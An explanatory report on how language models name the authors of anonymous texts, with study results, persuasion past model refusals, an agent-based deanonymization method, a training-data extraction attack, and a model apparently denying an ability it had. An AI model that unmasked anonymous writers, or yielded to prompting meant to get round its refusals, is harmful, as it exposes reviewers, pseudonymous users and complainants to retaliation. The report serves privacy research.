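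Researchers gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about 300 words from each of several hundred OkCupid dating profiles written in 2012. It got the writer's gender right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for a baseline that used only the size of each group. It also beat the baseline on college education (79% against 56%) and ethnicity (82% against 60%), but did worse on sexual orientation (67% against 93%). Removing profiles with words that gave away the writer's gender made little difference. On student essays too recent to have been in the training data, the model still got gender right 80% of the time. However, picking the writer's name from millions is far harder than choosing between two genders.

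Language models' ability to name the author of an unsigned text came to wider attention in April 2026. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes testing each new model by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, named her from 125 words about the television series *Servant of the People*. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

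Piper had switched off memory and used Claude's incognito mode. She got the same answer through a direct connection to the model, and so did a friend on his own computer. The draft was a political column, which limited the number of likely authors, so she tried other kinds of writing. Claude also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. The application essay needed a longer prompt because Claude tended to avoid identifying a student. That essay also mentioned her time in competitive debating, which may have been a clue.

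Claude could not name friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. When she pasted in one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, including Piper. It attributed a second friend's writing to a third. Piper suggests that people pick up habits of style from their social circle.

Others soon repeated the test. Megan McArdle did so for a Washington Post opinion column, according to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes her results. Claude needed 1,441 words to identify her from a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier, 1,132 from a more recent science fiction novel, and as few as 124 from the eulogy she gave for her mother. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that Claude named him too, although he considers himself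 one of the most minor personalities to have written online.

Other writers tried this without success. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills describes giving Claude a whole post from a blog he writes under his own name. Claude could not identify him, even though the text accidentally included the blog's title. Successes make better stories than failures, so these reports don't show how common the ability is.

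The ability also varied between versions of Claude. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up to *Claude knows who you are* by the same writer, reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused much more often and never guessed his name correctly. Some readers thought Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability, while others thought the ability itself had weakened. One of these readers needed four turns to persuade Opus 4.8 to guess who wrote an article, and its first twenty guesses were wrong. But the same model had named this reader from 500 words of an unpublished post, so it had not lost the ability altogether.

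### A test on 15,136 private reviews

Earlier evidence was anecdotal, but in November 2026 Desai and colleagues tested models on 18,677 texts. They gave each model one text at a time and asked it to name the author as precisely as it could, even if it was unsure. They told it to list its observations with quotations from the text, weigh them, identify the decisive ones, and then give a name and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model had no web search or other tools, no list of candidates, and no writing samples for comparison.

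Most of the texts were peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers, from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). There were 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had been public. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had access because he had helped run the conference's review process. He ran this part of the study alone and did not share the reviews with his colleagues. A university ethics board approved the study.

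No public document linked a reviewer to a review, so a model could not have memorised the answer. To name the reviewer correctly, it had to connect the review it was given with what it had learned about that person from other sources, such as published papers. The ability to infer the name is therefore an unintended capability rather than leakage.

The researchers added 398 private reviews by six people, four of whom were on the team. The other texts were public but dated from after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 came out later, but its knowledge cutoff was in June. The table shows how often each model named the right author.

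| Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private reviews (398) | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Public reviews (1,559) | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Research papers (120) | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
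| Stories (206) | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, the researchers accepted small differences in the name, such as an abbreviated first name. Fable 5.2 scored 50.2% on these reviews when only exact matches counted. Scores on the public reviews are low partly because detection software classified about half of them as AI-written. When those are excluded, Fable 5.2 named 39.3% of the reviewers.

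A person trying to unmask a reviewer would usually have more information. ICML publishes a list of its reviewers, but not which papers they reviewed. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on that list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible accuracy was 84.1%. Fable 5.2 correctly named about nine in ten of the reviewers who were on the list.

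These reviewers were unusually easy to recognise because machine-learning researchers publish many papers, most of which are free to read online. The 55.5% figure therefore doesn't apply to letters to a local newspaper.

### Account data, topic or a favourite guess

Piper's readers wondered whether Claude had really recognised her writing. When one of them gave Claude her text, it kept suggesting writers from a list in the reader's saved preferences. Text saved in a user's account can therefore supply a name, as when Claude Code quoted its owner's email address. But after the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

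Account data explains even less of the ICML result. The models received no account details, and one person ran all the tests. Even if the models had received Daumé's account details, those could have suggested his name, but not the names of thousands of other reviewers.

The topic of the text is a more serious rival explanation. Kaj Sotala, a writer on the forum LessWrong, gave Claude Opus 4.7 five of his posts and asked for its five best guesses at the author of each. It put him first every time. The other people it named were all from the forum's community or its fringes, often with very different styles, and one of them appeared in all five lists. Claude may have recognised the community and then used the subject to choose a member, or it may have recognised Sotala and filled the list with people like him. Sotala thinks the second is more likely.

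Desai and colleagues tested how often Opus 5.5 could name an author from a paper's topic alone. For 34 recent papers, they gave it only five keywords and asked for two researchers who worked on the problem. At least one of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when the model had the title and abstract, and to 76% when it had the full text and was asked who wrote it. Topic therefore accounts for much of the model's success with papers but very little of its success with reviews. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 28.4% of the time when it had the review, compared with 2.0% when it had only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper.

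A review also has content of its own, such as the reviewer's pet objections, so this doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 used style. Rewording the text separates style from content better. When another model rewrote the private reviews in a less distinctive style but kept their meaning, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16%. For papers, it fell only from 35% to 31%. Style seems to matter much more in reviews than in papers.

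A reader of Piper's article offered a third explanation. Piper has often asked models to guess an author, and if her posts about this were in the training data, Claude might have learned that she is a good answer to such questions. Mills makes the related point that Claude attributes writing by anyone in Piper's niche to Piper, its best-known member.

Both suggestions have a basis in probability. The best guess is the writer with the highest score when how well the text fits them is multiplied by how likely they were to be the author before anyone looked at the text. Suppose a message fits an unknown friend of Piper's ten times better than it fits Piper, but Piper is 100 times as likely to be the author of a text that the model encounters. Piper is then ahead by ten to one, so the model names her. The mistakes with her friends are consistent with this.

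A tendency to guess one favourite name can't explain the larger results. A model that gave the same name for every ICML review would be right about once in 3,300 times on average, and few of those reviewers are likely to be known for guessing games. Such a tendency could still have helped in Piper's case. One test would be to give Opus 4.7 a few hundred unpublished columns by lesser-known writers from her circle and count how often it wrongly named her.

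Another experiment by Desai and colleagues suggests that Opus 5.5's weights link particular accounts with features of their writing. They gave the model only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written them. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 (45%) of the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and had already recognised from real comments. It named none of the 149 users whom it neither rated as familiar nor had recognised. Because the same model wrote the imitations and guessed their author, this doesn't show that the imitations would fool a person.

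### What makes a writer recognisable

On Reddit, accuracy rose steeply with how much a user had written. The table groups comments by how many posts and comments their author had made in the same forum over a year.

| Posts and comments in a year | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

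The success rate also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest that developers may train models on more text from programming forums.

Fable 5.2 also identified fiction writers more often when they had more ratings on the book site Goodreads. It named the right writer for all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings, half of the stories by authors with 1,000 to 10,000, and 4% of the stories by authors with no profile there.

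Nobody outside the companies can count how much of a person's writing is in the training data, so Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. The ratings predicted well whom a model could identify. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings separated the users it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of posts.

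Letting a model reason for longer helped mainly with people it rated as slightly familiar. Fable 5.2's accuracy on their Reddit comments rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, though there were only about 19 such users. For very familiar users, accuracy stayed near 90% at every setting.

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. These stories differ in more than length, but McArdle's tests showed the same pattern for a single writer. The kind of text also mattered in her tests, where Claude needed about nine times as many words to identify her from her science fiction as from her eulogy.

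Some texts contain strong clues to their author. Reviewers often recommend their own papers, and Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 80% of the public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of the rest. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, and they account for about a quarter of Fable 5.2's correct answers.

### When a confident answer is right

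A name is more useful to a snooper if the model's stated confidence indicates whether the name is right. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers on the public texts, and 87% of those answers were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong names given with at least 80% confidence. DeepSeek's model gave a confidence of at least 25% for 72% of its answers, but only 7% of those were correct.

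For 1,000 such texts, Fable 5.2 would give about 250 confident answers, of which 217 would be right and 33 wrong. Its less confident answers would contain only about 53 more correct names, so a person who ignored every answer with a confidence below 25% would miss few correct names.

The 87% depends on who wrote the texts. Suppose a forum has only a tenth as many recognisable writers, and the model gives confident wrong names at the same rate. The model would then give about 22 right names and 33 wrong ones, so only 40% of its confident answers would be right. An employer who used the model to find the author of an anonymous complaint could easily accuse the wrong person.

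Repeating the question helps a little. The researchers asked Fable 5.2 about 1,240 Reddit comments five times each. It gave the same name all five times for 404 comments, and that name was correct for 310 of them (77%). Agreement between runs is evidence that a name is correct but doesn't prove it, as with the text that Weiss recovered from Claude.

### Finding a writer through the web

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified people by giving a model web search and letting it work as an agent, planning and carrying out a series of steps by itself. The agent received a profile rather than a single text. A model had compiled the profile from everything a person had posted, and it included facts such as their city, career and interests.

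The researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the agent's answers. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent to find each person. It identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

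The agent also tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed. It seems to have found nine, mainly because they had described research that they published before or after the interview. The researchers checked the matches by hand but could not fully confirm them.

In another test, the researchers replaced open web search with a fixed pool of candidates. One model extracted identifying details from the posts, a search program found the most similar profiles, and a stronger model compared the best few and rated its confidence. The researchers accepted only the most confident matches, so that 99% were right. At that standard, the method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older technique without language models.

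Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be too high for people who are trying to hide, since people who link their accounts in public are not. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to people who are hiding. They conclude that the practical obscurity that protected users of pseudonyms "no longer holds". A skilled investigator could have noticed the same clues, but would have needed hours for each person.

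The two methods put different people at risk. An agent can identify someone the model did not learn about in training, as long as a staff page or profile is online and the person has mentioned enough about their life. Fable 5.2 could name an ICML reviewer with web search off, from a text with no biographical details, but only if it had learned about that reviewer in training. Someone who combined the two methods could probably identify more people than either study did.

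### Who can be named, and who cannot yet

The people most at risk are those who have written a lot under one name and also write without it, such as established novelists, columnists, senior researchers and the busiest members of specialist forums. Even without finding a legal name, a model that recognises a Reddit username could link a confession from a throwaway account to the same person's main account, which may contain years of personal details.

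Most other people are harder to name. Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors it rated as unknown. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the Reddit users at least once, but the study included only comments of at least 200 words, much longer than a typical Reddit comment, from forums chosen because people write at length there.

Having some writing online is not enough for a model to identify someone's unsigned text. Mills had blogged for more than ten years, and one of his readers, an academic with hundreds of pages of technical writing online, reported that Opus 4.7 could not identify them from their travel writing even when told their field. But Mills and the reader both tested models from the spring of 2026. Fable 5.2 matched almost twice as many Reddit comments to their writers as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Mills cautioned that nobody could tell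 how quickly models would progress from identifying famous writers to identifying everyone else.

Academic peer review may be affected first, because few people are qualified to review any given paper. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, quotes a later article in which Piper calls the erosion of anonymity "still incomplete" but doubts that anonymous review will survive it. Weinberg points out that the reviewers who already sign their names are mostly senior and secure. Senior reviewers also seem to be the easiest to recognise. Opus 5.5 named the two most senior of the six private reviewers in 66% of their ordinary reviews, and the other four in 23%. A junior researcher who criticises a powerful colleague is less likely to be identified than the average suggests, but has more to lose if it happens.

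One reader of Weinberg's article was less worried. This reader argued that specialists can often guess an author from the topic and style, and that anyone determined to identify the author of a philosophy paper can usually find a draft online, so the system already depends partly on people choosing not to look.

### Explanations made up for correct guesses

The models often gave Piper nonsensical reasons, even when they named the right author. Claude argued that effective altruists, members of a charitable movement she has written about, famously love *To Be or Not to Be*, the film she had reviewed, but she doubts that they do. ChatGPT said her college application essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living. Claude also supported correct guesses about Sotala's writing by saying that he had written about certain subjects before, when he was fairly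 sure he hadn't.

Piper thinks the models respond to patterns too subtle to describe and invent detective-style explanations afterwards. One of her readers agreed, citing Claude's statement that it keeps no record of how it reaches an answer, though this too is only a model's account of its own workings.

The explanations that Desai and colleagues collected were more accurate. They extracted claims about the outside world, such as who had published on a subject, from four models' explanations for 2,000 ICML reviews, and had Gemini 4 Argon check the claims with Google Search. Argon found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it could assess. It was also one of the four models, so it was partly checking its own work. Most of the observations in the explanations concerned the review itself and could not be checked this way.

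A model's observations about a text may be accurate without being the reason it named the author. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a *New Yorker* story to Joyce Carol Oates and mentioned its fragmentary sentences, frequent openings with "For" and menacing speech without quotation marks. The model could equally have recognised Oates first and then described her style. The prompt asked for observations before the name, but the order in which the model wrote them does not establish the order in which it computed them.

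In a related experiment, where models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, Desai and colleagues tested one kind of clue by altering it. Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before modern chatbots as proof that a person wrote the text. The researchers took 190 texts that contained dates and changed every year in them to 2026. At most four of the model's verdicts changed, no more than when they asked again without altering the texts. The dates were a plausible reason but had almost no effect on the verdicts. The researchers did not report a similar test of the clues models cited when naming an author.

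An explanation can still help a reader judge whether a name is right. Fable 5.2 was correct more often when its explanation mentioned a reviewer's technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and less often when it mentioned general features such as the review's layout. If the explanation mentions nothing more specific than a peer review's headings and scores, the name is probably a guess.

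## Whether the designers could have known

The journalist Piper, rather than Anthropic, brought Claude's ability to name authors to wide attention. She found it with a test she runs on every new model. Calling such an ability unintended can mean that the system's makers did not aim for it, did not foresee it, did not find it in testing, or knew about it and released the system anyway. Several of these can be true at once. For example, a company may foresee a leak it never wanted, run the wrong test for it, and release the system believing the problem is solved.

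### Four meanings of "unintended"

People usually judge whether makers intended a result by looking at what the product was designed to do, including its terms of use and the requests it refuses. This is good evidence that a result was unintended when the result damages the product, as when SwiftKey suggested strangers' email addresses. It is weaker evidence for abilities, because developers do not publish everything they train a model to do. Readers of *Claude doesn't know who you are* disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained Claude to identify authors. One thought Anthropic had no reason to, since the skill has little commercial value and would look bad. Another replied that the task has good training data, and that a developer might train on as many such tasks as it can find.

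Outsiders seldom know whether a model's designers foresaw a result. A safeguard against it is good evidence that they did, because designers have to think of a request before they can train a model to refuse it. Earlier published research on that kind of result shows only that they could have foreseen it.

A developer that did not find an ability in testing may have looked for it without success, or may never have looked. These cases are easy to confuse, but only an unsuccessful search is evidence of whether the model has the ability.

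Only a statement made at or before release can show that a company knew about a system's ability and released the system anyway. OpenAI made such a statement in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the report it published with a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI had tested whether the model could name the city in a picture. It wrote that this ability could help users find a place, but could also locate people who did not want to be found. It released the model, noting that in most cases the model could not identify a location more precisely than the city.

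The table gives the claim that the public evidence best supports in each case.

| Case | Best-supported claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layzell's radio circuits | Not foreseen | He was looking for oscillators and found the radio explanation afterwards. |
| Usernames as tokens | Not foreseen | A program chose the tokens, and OpenAI seems to have acted only after outsiders found them. |
| Race in X-rays | Not foreseen | Radiologists widely assumed that nobody could read it from an X-ray. |
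| SwiftKey's suggestions | Not found in testing | The company switched off syncing after strangers' details appeared. |
| Lee Luda's replies | Foreseen | Scatter Lab said it had removed names and numbers beforehand. |
| Text recovered from ChatGPT | Foreseen, but apparently not its extent | Researchers had published on memorisation since 2019. |
| Copied faces and photographs | Not aimed at | The generators' purpose was to make new pictures. |
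| Claude's training document | Not aimed at | Anthropic's confirmation left open whether it had expected users to recover the text. |
| My AI's use of location | Known | The hidden instructions included the user's city. |
| Grok's home addresses | Not aimed at | xAI's terms prohibit using Grok to violate privacy. |
| Wrong helpline numbers and the Holmen story | Foreseen in general | Hallucination was a familiar problem. |
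| People You May Know | Foreseen | The team had a rule against suggesting "the mistress to the wife". |
| Locating photographs | Known, at least to city level | OpenAI had tested an earlier model for it. |
| Naming authors | Probably not aimed at, but foreseeable | A 2024 study described GPT-4's base model doing it. |

### The argument from late discovery

The main lesson that people draw from such cases takes the form of an argument:

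1. Outsiders found the behaviour after release.
2. The developers had tested the system before release.
3. Tests sample only a small part of what a model can do.
4. A clean test therefore does not show that an ability is absent.

The conclusion depends only on the premise about sampling. The history matters because it shows that actual tests have missed abilities, but it is less clear-cut than the argument makes it seem.

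Outsiders publicised most of these cases, but they were not always the first to know. Facebook's engineers had their rule long before Hill's great-aunt appeared in her suggestions, and OpenAI had tested for location before users of o3 began posting their results. The ChatGPT leak is a better example of outside discovery. On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, who was working on another paper, noticed that certain prompts made ChatGPT behave strangely. His team realised that the output contained training data only on 31 July, when they compared it with the Pile.

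*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a research summary, notes that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, so people had probably spent more than a billion hours with it. Yet as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had noticed how often it could repeat training data. In their strongest attack, more than 5% of its output was copied word for word from that data, in passages at least 50 tokens long.

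A billion hours of use is a weaker test than it sounds, because few users would have typed anything like the prompts that caused the leak, and they could hardly have recognised copied text. Suppose ChatGPT wrote 5,000 tokens in each of those hours and 0.02% of them were copied, the share the researchers found when they prompted it with ordinary snippets of web text. Users would have received a billion copied tokens, enough for 20 million passages of 50 tokens, and nearly all of it would have looked like normal writing. The researchers could identify the copies because they had terabytes of web text to search.

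The premise about sampling is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 prompts and none produces a private phone number. The true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, since at that rate a test of 10,000 prompts would produce no private numbers one time in 20. If users sent a billion similar prompts a day, they would receive 300,000 private numbers at that rate. This upper limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. No number of ordinary prompts would have shown the researchers how much text ChatGPT produced in response to the unusual ones.

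Gwern writes in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* that "Sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". (*Truesight* is a nickname for a model's ability to infer things about a writer from a text.) He calls what people can easily get out of a model by prompting a "loose lower bound" on what it can infer. The model may be unable to put the knowledge into words, it may have reasons to deceive the user, or nobody may have thought to ask. Even a correct name may not show knowledge, because it may come from account data or luck.

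But a test that finds nothing can still be good evidence that a model lacks an ability, if the test would probably have detected it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model can name authors, and runs a test that would detect the ability 90% of the time. If the test finds nothing, that chance falls to about 9%. If the test would have detected the ability only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to 49%. How much a clean result shows therefore depends on what the developer tested for.

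### What the system cards test

Published tests of identification mostly measure whether a model refuses to identify someone, not whether it could. OpenAI tested GPT-4V on pictures of celebrities and members of Congress, and on pictures of employees to represent private individuals. The model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, and OpenAI reported that it could reduce the model's accuracy to 0%.

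That 0% suggests the model was declining to answer. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so a model guessing at random would have been right about 20% of the time. OpenAI also wrote that it hoped someday to let blind users identify people, as sighted people do, while addressing the privacy concerns. The refusals were a policy, and the published score does not measure how many faces the model could have named without it.

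In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) gives o3 a score of 1.00 for ordinary requests to identify people and 0.95 for requests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 0.77 for the older model o1 on the latter. These scores must measure refusals, because OpenAI had trained the models to refuse and treats a higher score as better, even though it describes the evaluation as a study of their ability to identify people. The card's safety evaluations include no test of whether the models can work out where a photograph was taken, although its introduction mentions that they can crop and transform images while they reason.

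The same card does measure what o3 can recall about people, as a test for hallucination. On questions about publicly available facts, o3 was right 59% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time. The 59% could concern someone worried about privacy, though the test used public facts.

The more recent cards are similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has more than 200 pages but lists no section on identifying people, places or authors in its table of contents. The closest test is on tracking and surveillance. Another Claude model plays a user with a harmful aim, and Anthropic counts the conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Without hidden instructions, Mythos 5.1 did worse on this test than Mythos 5. Because the test measures only behaviour in these conversations, a model could pass all of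 them and still be able to recognise thousands of writers.

The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports how safely the model responds to disallowed requests that combine text and images. In a note on separate tests of whether the model behaves as intended, OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Here a developer comes close to the conclusion of the argument from late discovery.

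Companies may run tests they don't publish, so a missing section does not prove that nobody looked. In a comment under his own post, Stevens recalled that the card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model recognising a native Russian speaker from about six bland English words. If he remembered correctly, Anthropic had seen one of its models infer a writer's background before Opus 4.7 named Piper.

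### Could they have looked?

The late discovery of a leak can make developers seem more helpless than they were. Researchers had shown in 2021 that GPT-2 could repeat training data, including contact details that a researcher had put online. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on GPT-4 that it had trained that model not to do this. The researchers who attacked ChatGPT had found some memorisation in every model they had studied, and wrote that it would have been more surprising if ChatGPT had memorised nothing. They thought somebody should have found the leak earlier.

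A targeted test would also have been cheap. The attack on ChatGPT cost about $200 in queries. Locating Shi and colleagues' 525 photographs cost less than 20 cents each, or less than $105 in total. Piper needed only a few unpublished drafts. A developer could do some of this more easily than outsiders, because it already has the training data that they have to reconstruct from the web.

The designers' best defence is that a test looks cheap once somebody knows what to test for. A model might do any number of things, and a developer that tested for each, even at $200 a test, would soon run out of time. This defence is convincing for Layzell's circuits, because nobody designing an oscillator would have thought to check whether it was a radio. OpenAI also has a partial defence, since the ChatGPT researchers concluded that even the best existing tests of memorisation would have missed most of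 what the model had stored.

The claim that designers could not have known is much weaker for identification. Privacy reviewers would ask early on whether a system can reveal who someone is or where they are, and OpenAI asked both questions about images in 2023. The ability to identify who wrote a text was less obvious to test for, but researchers had published evidence of it by 2024. After that, a developer could fairly claim not to have intended the ability, but could not fairly claim that it was unforeseeable.

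Developers could not easily foresee how good the models would become. OpenAI's reassurance in 2023 that GPT-4V could rarely locate a photograph more precisely than the city was out of date within two years, when GPT-5 placed some photographs within a few hundred metres. Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) describes OpenAI demonstrating o3's geographical skills a month after the model's release. OpenAI was by then promoting the ability, but its speaker said the company was still in the very early stages of "figuring out what these models can do".

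### Knowing and saying

A model can contain information that affects its calculations but does not appear in its answers when someone asks for it. Researchers loosely call this a gap between what the model "knows" and what it "says". Testers who look only at a model's answers cannot tell whether it lacks an ability or has learned not to display it.

*Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a benchmark, or standard test, that would measure models' ability to recognise writers even when they refuse to guess. Its author argues that most existing evidence consists of striking anecdotes, which show that recognition is possible but not how well models do it. Training may also have taught a model that speculating about people is rude. If it declines to guess, the tester learns nothing about what it could have guessed.

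The proposed remedy is to offer a fixed set of answers and, where possible, read the probability that the model gives each one. Suppose a tester supplies a text and four possible authors, labelled A to D. The model begins a refusal with a probability of 0.95, gives A a probability of 0.038, and gives B, C and D 0.004 each. A tester who read only the answers would see a refusal 19 times out of 20, but the probabilities show that the model rates A more than nine times as likely as any other candidate. A single correct top choice could be luck, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time, but 80 correct top choices in 100 texts could not be.

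The post also proposes controls for more ordinary explanations. Testers would mask names and places, reword the texts, and compare published writers with recruited volunteers whose work had never been in the training data. The author had not built the benchmark and did not expect to for at least a year. Desai and colleagues have since used several of the same controls, including private texts and rewording. They asked for a name even when the model was unsure, which makes it less likely, but still possible, that the model failed to name a writer it could identify.

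When Claude Opus 4.8 refused to name authors, it said it was unable to and dismissed reports that earlier versions could, according to one paraphrase in *Claude doesn't know who you are*. Yet it had named at least one author itself. One suspicion was that training had hidden the ability. One reader suggested instead that more computer-generated training data had weakened it, and another that Opus 4.8 was worse in general, since it also scored lower on some unrelated benchmarks.

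These explanations predict different results. If the model still has the ability but doesn't show it, the right author should still get an unusually high probability. If it has lost the ability, its top guesses should be right about as often as chance. One reader suggested giving a base model a blog post followed by "Posted by" and comparing its answer with the finished version's. If the base model names the writer and the finished one doesn't, post-training made the difference. Outsiders can try this with open models such as DeepSeek's, but only Anthropic can do it with Claude. Another reader wanted Anthropic to run tests when people raise such concerns and to publish the overall results.

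Gwern proposes measuring what a model knows about a writer without asking it any questions. He would use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second model that converts the numbers inside a language model into a long list of simpler features, most of them zero for any given text. Features that stay active across one person's writing on many topics would represent what the model has inferred about that person. A researcher could then force the model to treat one writer's text as another's and measure how much worse it predicts the next word. If assuming the right author improved prediction by 0.01 bits per character, a figure Gwern invented as an example, a 1,000-character text would be about 1,000 times as probable under the right author as under the wrong one. Gwern reports no results.

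METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, warns in OpenAI's system card for o3 that testing a model only after training gives outsiders limited assurance. Its suggestions include testing during development and allowing for *elicitation gaps*, the differences between what a model does in a test and what it can do.

### Who makes the discoveries

People affected by an output learn about it when it reaches them. Fernando learned from strangers' messages that Gemini was giving out his number, and Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself. People rarely discover an output about them that a stranger requested and kept private. If someone uses a model to find a woman's street from her holiday photograph, she may never learn that they know where she lives or how they found out.

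Hobbyists find abilities by experimenting. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists writings on author recognition, and several of the latest are posts by people who tried it on themselves or their friends. Journalists reach more people and can question companies, but they also tend to test their own names, as Novak did, or their own prose, as Piper did. Novak and Piper have both published far more than most people.

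Academics usually run controlled tests after striking examples have appeared, and measured success rates followed in this way for both photographs and author recognition. Campaign groups also do research. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that widely available models can work out where personal photographs were taken even after someone has removed the GPS data, and lists covert surveillance and doxxing among the risks.

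Incident databases collect such reports but add little evidence of their own. The OECD's entry on the phone number that Meta's assistant gave Barry Smethurst, *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, draws on news articles. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and the reasons for classifying the event as an incident, and the OECD warns readers in a notice not to take the information as its official view.

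The entry records the industry, the kind of harm and the people affected, but has no field for how the number got into the answer. Its title calls the event a leak, although the assistant may have invented part of the number. A researcher who counted leaks by searching the database's titles could therefore include chance matches.

### Why reported cases cannot give a rate

Calculating a rate requires the number of times something happened and the number of times it could have happened. News reports and databases supply neither. Suppose half of the wrong phone numbers that chatbots give out are in use, one user in five contacts the number, one contacted owner in 50 learns that a chatbot was responsible, and one in 100 of those owners reaches a journalist. There would be one news report for every 50,000 wrong numbers given out. If owners were ten times as likely to learn the cause and ten times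 as likely to reach a journalist, there would be one for every 500, and a reader couldn't tell from the report which figure was closer to the truth.

Demonstrations of an ability have the opposite bias, because people tend to report successes and not failures. One reader of Stevens's post imagined 1,000 people a week asking Claude to identify them. Ten succeed and announce that anonymity is dead, while the other 990 report nothing. Readers then see only successes, even though the test works 1% of the time. Stevens's own results also varied. Claude named him in at least 90% of his attempts on the first day and about 15% on the second, under what he thought were the same conditions. If he had first tried it on the second day, he might have concluded that it hardly worked.

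To measure a rate, researchers have to choose the cases before they know the results and count the failures, as Desai and colleagues did with 15,136 reviews. That rate still doesn't measure how often people use a model to unmask a reviewer, which only the companies can see. In 2023 OpenAI examined part of the traffic from more than 1,000 early users of GPT-4V, partly to learn how they used it to identify people. About 20% of the sampled prompts asked for general explanations or descriptions of a picture, including questions such as "where" or "who is this?"

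## What reduces these disclosures, and what does not

A company that learns its chatbot has given out a private phone number can clean the training data, alter the trained model or filter the product's answers. The right fix depends on how the number got into the answer. Cleaning the training data does not stop the product from fetching the number from a website, and a number already in the model's weights stays there even if the website is taken down.

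### Cleaning the training data

Because models memorise repeated text most readily, developers often remove duplicates before training. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 study led by Katherine Lee in which this cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Nasr and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in the models they tested. Near-duplicates may be part of the reason. Software that looks for exact copies keeps two versions of a page that differ only in their date, and later research cited in *Merlin* found that near-duplicates contribute to memorisation about 80% as much as exact ones. Similarly, if a woman's phone number appears in her signature under 50 different emails, none of the emails is a duplicate, so all 50 copies of the number stay.

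The problem may grow as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that differently worded texts with the same meaning affect a more capable model's weights in the same way. Ten rewritten versions of a news story that all include the same phone number could therefore affect such a model much like ten copies of one version.

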